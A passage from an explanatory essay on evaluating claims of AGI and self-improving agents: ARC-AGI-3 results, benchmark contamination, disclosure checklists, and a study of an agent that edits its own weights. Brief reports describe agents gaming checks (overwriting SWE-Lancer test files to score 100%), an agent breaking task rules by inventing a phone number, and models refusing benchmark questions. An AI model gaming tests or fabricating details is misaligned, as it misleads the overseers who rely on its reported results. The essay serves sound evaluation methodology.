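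Researchers can check this by testing whether systems that score higher on one test also do better on many others. *Artificiality's First Exam*, for instance, compares its results with the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6.2 Astra, a high scorer on ARC-AGI-3, has had a mixed reception elsewhere. The company Every tried it on its own work and, in a review that thezvi quotes, complained that it stopped too soon on complete coding projects. Nobody on Every's team who tried the model switched back to it. These are informal impressions, and other users praised the model's mathematics, but they show why scoring 100% on the games isn't enough to establish progress toward general intelligence.

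### Could developers have trained for the test?

Self-generated curricula make this harder to exclude. A model can invent puzzles that resemble a benchmark, solve them, check the answers, train on the successful reasoning and repeat this millions of times. The foundation believes leading models had trained heavily on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it. While solving one such puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 means green, although its prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

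Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 raised similar doubts. The Decoder called targeted data and training a plausible factor and reported that the gains appeared smaller in independent tests. The semi-private games also pass through the companies' servers during testing, which creates a small risk of leaks.

In the benchmark's defence, training on lookalike games can help a model read the grid, but it can't give the model the rules of a private game that works differently. There is also some evidence from outside the benchmark, where GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after its training data ended, though OpenAI chose that example. A one-time test on unannounced games in another format would be more convincing because developers couldn't prepare for it.

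### Does the score measure learning?

A program can do well on an interactive puzzle without learning anything general about it. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that records the states it has visited and systematically explores new ones. Without any training, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six preview games. This put it third on the private leaderboard, well ahead of agents based on leading language models.

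The final benchmark's scoring answers much of this objection, because a search that takes ten times as many moves as a person earns almost nothing. Recordings of play offer further evidence, as they show that GPT-6 Astra kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand it had made up for the games. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed this as a sign that the model builds symbolic models of the world, an approach he had long advocated, but called its robustness the key unanswered question.

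The score counts moves within a game but ignores earlier training, which Chollet included in his idea of efficiency. The comparison between AdA and human players in XLand has the same limitation. Adults also bring decades of experience to the test, and there is no agreed way to compare that experience with a model's training. The claim that GPT-6 Astra learns these games from fewer moves than people is therefore much better supported than the claim that it is a more efficient learner overall.

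Low scores can also be misleading. *Artificiality's First Exam* counts refusals, timeouts and badly formatted answers as failures, and its researchers had to try second versions of three Claude models because the first ones often refused to answer.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that some people can solve each one. An average person who tried them all would not score 100%. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them finished it. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, and the designers kept 135. OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. If that is roughly right, GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% is already well above the human average.

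The baseline also became easier to match. It is now the median player, but it was originally the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. If the second-best player needed 20 actions and the median player needed 28, an agent that took 28 actions would score 51% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. The change alone can't explain GPT-6 Astra's result, because on the adapted setup at its highest reasoning effort, the model used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

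The systems and people also differ in cost. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $75 per game. The difference matters to an employer deciding whom to give the work to, but not to an evaluator measuring how much experience a system needs.

### Humanity's First Exam

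A system that learns difficult games quickly may still make mistakes on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, arranged in groups of four closely related questions. One task, shown in Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, is to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

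The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related questions, their average fell to 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

Part of the fall comes from errors compounding, as they do in a job with many steps. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. People make slips too, so a fair comparison must measure how consistently they answer the same questions, as well as whether they can answer them. The researchers also chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the exam probably overstates how often models fail at everyday tasks.

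How much these failures matter depends on the definition of general intelligence. Weak visual perception directly lowers a system's score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, while Morris and colleagues would allow some weak areas in a system that does well at most tasks. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI suspects that trick questions have limited practical relevance, because AI systems may catch such mistakes during larger tasks. That is plausible for a misread sentence, but a system that misreads an image may misread it again when it checks.

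### Using tests that people already take seriously

Epoch AI suggests evaluating AI through existing practices in which people judge one another's work, such as publishing a law review article or competing for a best-paper award. The official judges did this at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where they graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Using existing practices makes the comparison between AI and humans fairer, and AI developers don't design the tasks.

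A single award would still be evidence of only one skill. Entering one system, with the same harness and settings, in many unrelated practices would give stronger support for generality. Its developers would have to choose the practices in advance and include some that require learning an unfamiliar subject. This would be slow and expensive, but it would address all four premises better than another set of puzzles.

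### Are the critics moving the goalposts?

Supporters of AGI claims often complain that whenever AI passes a test, critics invent a harder one. The ARC series seems to fit this complaint. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes each version as a response to limitations revealed by progress on the previous one. Samuel Albanie, who worked on Humanity's First Exam, wrote "arc-agi-3 is dead", followed by "long live arc-agi-4", when GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%.

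People usually reply that passing a test shows only what the test was built to measure. This reply is persuasive when the test's makers stated its limits in advance. ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating it would not prove AGI. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* made a similar statement about its very difficult academic questions while leading models still did badly on them.

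Passing a test can still refute specific claims about what AI cannot do. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI. After testing GPT-6 Astra, it acknowledged that the model had surpassed human parity by that measure. A critic who had cited the scores below 1% as proof that AI could not learn unfamiliar games would have to withdraw that claim, but could still reasonably doubt that the model can run a business.

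No finite set of tests can prove AGI under the ARC Prize Foundation's definition, because it covers every skill a human can acquire. Passing a test only removes one possible objection to the claim, although a clear failure can refute it. The series of tests would naturally end if nobody could find another task that ordinary people learn easily and AI systems don't. ARC Prize is now considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Most people would fail those tests too, so if ARC Prize required AGI to pass them, the complaint that it was moving the goalposts would be much more justified.

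## What should a report disclose before its claims are believed?

Readers can interpret GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, only if they know which setup produced each. Most published scores lack some of the details needed to interpret them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of them, the report omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt's wording or the maximum answer length. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several had, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

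Reports on self-improving agents should disclose more than reports on ordinary models, because the agents change between tests. The table lists eleven things to disclose, the error each prevents and the claim each lets readers test.

| What to disclose | Error it prevents | Claim it makes testable |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and the measures, fixed in advance | Reporting only the measure that happened to improve | Cause: the gain is more than luck |
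| Every run | Mistaking the best run for a typical one | Reliability |
| Full logs | Counting a cheat as a success, or a faulty task as a failure | Occurrence: the agent really did the task |
| Human interventions | Crediting the agent with a person's work | Cause: the agent improved by itself |
| Budget | Mistaking extra attempts for a better agent | Cause: the method beats spending the same amount more simply |
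| Underlying model and harness | Crediting self-improvement with a model upgrade | Cause: the agent's own changes produced the gain |
| Baselines | Mistaking a weak starting point for a strong method | Cause; compounding, if one baseline is the old improver |
| How the developers held out tasks | Mistaking memorisation for a broader skill | Transfer; generality, if the tasks vary enough |
| Who or what graded | Mistaking a lenient grader for a better agent | Reliability |
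| Losses on tasks once solved | Hiding damage behind a rising average | Reliability: old abilities last |
| A repetition by outsiders | Trusting a result that depends on one team's luck or mistakes | All of the above |

### What goes wrong without these details

Suppose self-improvement has no effect, and the developers check 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck. The chance that at least one shows such a gain is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Developers can avoid this by preregistering the test, which means publishing the hypothesis and measures before running it. *Reproducibility* (2025) points out that AI research venues do not require this.

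*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments need preregistration more than expensive ones do, because researchers can easily try many versions and report the one that worked. Some researchers disagree and consider preregistration pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Researchers could also try many versions before registering, so the paper's template includes a question about how many prompts and which models they tried beforehand. Vaid's 17 preregistered experiments on cheating show that the practice is workable.

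An agent can appear to improve between runs even when nothing about it has changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents 60,000 times on software-repair tasks and found that an agent's score on the whole benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the study's estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

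Logs can reveal faults in the test as well as in the agent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined 13 models on the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. When they excluded those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents had almost never solved a faulty task all five times, and a reader who saw only the scores would have blamed the agents for those failures.

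Reports should also define what they count as success. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends separate figures for the tasks an agent attempted, those it technically completed, those it completed within the rules, and those an outside check confirmed as complete. The App Store agent, for example, completed its task but broke the rules by inventing a phone number. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only from the logs.

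*AI4AI-Bench* uses a strict baseline: the project's existing code, run with the same hardware, time limit, grader and data as the agent's version, so that only the code differs. This shows whether the agent's change helped, but not whether a human expert would have done better. *AI Agents That Matter* also supports using repeated attempts as a baseline, because they outperformed complex agents on a set of programming problems at a much lower cost.

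An average score can also rise even though the agent now fails tasks it used to solve. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks before self-improvement and 65 afterwards, it may have gained five and lost none, or gained 25 and lost 20. Someone who relied on the agent for one of those 20 tasks would be worse off despite the higher score.

Outsiders can repeat a study much more easily when they have its materials. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the central claims of machine-learning papers. The best success rate was 41% when the researchers had released their code, data and model weights, and 15% when the agents had to rebuild the method from the paper. These figures do not estimate how many papers are wrong, because the agents also make mistakes.

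### Published checklists

In 1988, critics within AI were already asking whether a program's developers had tuned it to a single example, whether it performed as they had predicted, and what happened when they removed one of its parts. Answers to these questions would have settled much of the argument over AM. The critics also wanted journals to publish negative results.

Ren and colleagues propose that reports on self-improving agents disclose the starting performance, the performance after a fixed budget, the learning curve, the results on held-out tasks, any losses on tasks the agent once solved, and all resources used, including human input. They also recommend using one judge to guide the improvement and a different one for the final score. The judge's budget should be separate from the agent's, because a judge with more time to examine the work may give a different score even if the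 agent hasn't changed.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for benchmarks. It mainly requires that a task be solvable if and only if the agent has the ability being tested, and that the grader pass an attempt if and only if it succeeded. The checklist also covers how openly developers report a benchmark's limitations. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and none met every reporting criterion.

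| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | The share of correct kernels is about 31 points too high |
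| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

On τ-bench, an agent that did nothing beat one built on GPT-4o. This result and the errors Kirgis and colleagues found show that the benchmark gave both undeserved passes and undeserved failures. The KernelBench figure comes from rechecking kernels that Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer produced.

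Developers of self-improving agents need both lists, because a careful record of improvement is of little use if the test is broken, and even a sound test does not show what caused a gain. Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to clear all leftover data before each task, but this rule needs adapting because a self-improving agent has to keep what it has learned. Evaluators can reset the game or website and preserve the agent's memory, as long as they report exactly what persists.

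Ren and colleagues' list of reporting items omits full logs, a plan fixed in advance and replication by outsiders. Reuel and colleagues' framework, based on 52 papers about evaluation, includes preregistration and replication.

A report can follow a checklist in little space. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) covers Zhu and colleagues' three parts in two paragraphs and names its main gap, the lack of a comparison with human researchers. But developers can fill in a checklist inaccurately, so *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that outsiders should score such disclosures rather than rely on the developers' own account.

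### A study that meets much of the standard

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, tested an agent that edits its own weights. The agent is the language model Qwen3.5-27B, which does household tasks in a text-only simulation. It has 50 steps to complete a task such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. At "night", the researchers' term for a break between periods of work, the agent studies its record and can change its weights.

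On the second of four nights, the agent noticed that about a third of its practice steps had produced no action, because it had kept reasoning until it reached a limit of 512 tokens. It compared its network's internal activity during short and overlong replies and found a direction, u, that separated them. It then changed one of the network's 1,184 blocks of weights, W, to

W + 10uuᵀW.

This multiplies the component of that layer's output along u by eleven and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent kept the edit after a final check on 256 practice tasks that it had not been able to use earlier.

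The researchers then compared the edited agent with the original on held-out tasks, using 48 fresh random seeds for each task and the same seeds for both agents.

| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 41.6% | 45.2% |
| Tasks completed within 40 steps | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Steps without an action | 45.9% | 39.5% |
| Tokens per attempt | 15,100 | 13,900 |
| Steps per attempt | 38.5 | 37.2 |

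The 95% confidence interval for the gain in completed tasks runs from 1.9 to 5.2 points. Fan and colleagues tested the gain's significance with a sign-flip test. If the edit had no effect, each task's difference would be as likely to favour one agent as the other, so they flipped the signs of the differences at random 100,000 times and counted how often the average was at least as large as the observed one. For all five measures, this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these trials.

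They fixed the tasks, the seeds, the main measure and its significance level before the test. They added the other four measures during the test, before reading any results. An earlier test with eight seeds per task influenced the design, but they do not report its results. This omission matters little for the main finding, because the evidence would remain strong even after correcting for 20 such tests.

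The researchers also report that the edited agent did worse on 29% of tasks and better on 60%. Many of the declines may be due to chance. With 48 attempts per task, chance typically shifts the measured difference on a single task by about 7.5 points. If the agent had truly improved by 3.6 points on every task, it would still have appeared to get worse on roughly a quarter of them.

This is strong evidence that the edit helped, and the gain also appeared in rooms the agent had never practised in. It is less clear how much credit the agent deserves for finding the edit. Fan and colleagues describe the process as free of human intervention, but they advised the agent to look for an internal cause and gave it a ready-made function for this kind of edit. They also changed the rules after the first night to require larger tests, and the only successful edit came the next night.

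The study also omits an obvious baseline. The agent's main problem was that it wrote too much, which a person might have fixed by adding "be brief" to the prompt or raising the token limit. Fan and colleagues compare the edited agent only with the original, so they do not show that editing weights works better than these simpler fixes.

The paper's broadest claim is "stable, continual, recursive self-improvement", but the agent kept one edit in four nights, and the two later nights added nothing. The paper also claims that the edited agent gets further ahead the more it works, which is true only of the running total. A constant advantage of 3.6 percentage points adds up to about 1.7 extra completed tasks over 48 attempts, even if the agent never improves further.

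The claim that only the largest model can improve itself is also weak. The 27-billion-parameter model succeeded on one night out of four, while the 9- and 4-billion-parameter models were each tested on only one night. A model that succeeds on a quarter of nights has a 75% chance of failing on any given night. The smallest model could not do the tasks well enough to take part.

Fan and colleagues do not give the number of held-out tasks or report any independent replication. All the tasks were in one text simulation, so the suggestion that robots could learn this way remains untested.

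### Rewriting an announcement

A company that announces its agent "taught itself to master any world" can honestly claim only as much of this as its evidence supports.

Suppose it has only five videos from one training run, all set in worlds from its own generator. The strongest claim it can make is:

> "Our agent completed these five tasks at least once. We chose them from 200 attempts in worlds made by our own generator."

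If the company does not know how many attempts it made, it should say so. The videos cannot support the claim that the agent "taught itself", because they do not show what it could do before training or what people contributed.

Now suppose the company trains ten agents on tasks they choose themselves and ten on random tasks, with equal compute. It tests all 20 on 400 new worlds from the same generator, uses a program to grade them, and publishes every result. It could then write:

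> "Agents that chose their own training tasks completed 62% of new worlds from our generator, compared with 51% for agents trained on random tasks. The difference was 11 points (95% confidence interval: 5 to 17)."

This supports claims about reliability, cause, and transfer to new worlds of the same kind, but not claims about other kinds of worlds.

For stronger evidence, the company could freeze one agent and give it to an outside laboratory. The laboratory would then choose 12 unfamiliar games from different developers, publish its measures, and test the agent as it was before and after self-training. The announcement might become:

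> "In 12 games chosen by an outside laboratory, self-training raised our agent's success rate from 22% to 30%. It did better in seven games and worse in two, with no clear change in three."

This would be impressive, but a 30% success rate is not mastery. Even mastering all 12 games would not show that the agent could master "any world". If the laboratory had drawn the games at random from a large collection, 12 successes out of 12 would show, with 95% confidence, that the agent could master at least 78% of that collection.

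### Objections

The most common objection to repeating training runs is cost. Repeating a long training process 36 times to detect a one-point gain would be impractical for most laboratories, but larger gains can be detected with far fewer runs. Developers who can afford only one training run can still test the resulting agent many times, as Fan and colleagues did, but they should then limit their claims to that agent and not generalize about how well the method usually works.

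Reading logs is also expensive, and evaluators often use language models to do it, which can introduce new errors. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task, and that reading a few logs closely can reveal more than additional runs would. They still recommend checking the models' judgements against human judgements. Reuel and colleagues built a system to reduce the paperwork by collecting much of the information automatically from existing records.

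Companies also have trade secrets to protect, but disclosure does not require publishing everything. The guidelines of the AI conference NeurIPS, reprinted in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), allow researchers to withhold their code if they provide some other reasonable way to reproduce or verify the work, such as access to a hosted model. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details from logs and giving independent evaluators access to the rest.

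A third party can examine evidence that the public cannot see, as METR did at Anthropic. Readers then have to trust the third party's judgement, so it should disclose who paid it, what it could examine and what the company removed from the report. A company can also preregister a secret plan by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. When the company later releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the code and check that the text has not changed.

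Publishing full logs from a private test would reveal its tasks and allow developers to train on them. An outside group can instead hold the tasks, run the agent itself, and publish the scores with a few sample logs. Once it retires a task, it can release the remaining logs. This protection is weaker if the model runs on its developer's servers, as with ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games.

Strict standards could delay early results. A surprising video may lead other researchers to a good idea long before anyone can run a controlled study. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* allows such work if researchers label it as exploratory. A company can release a striking video the same day if it discloses in the caption how many attempts the video took and what people did to help.
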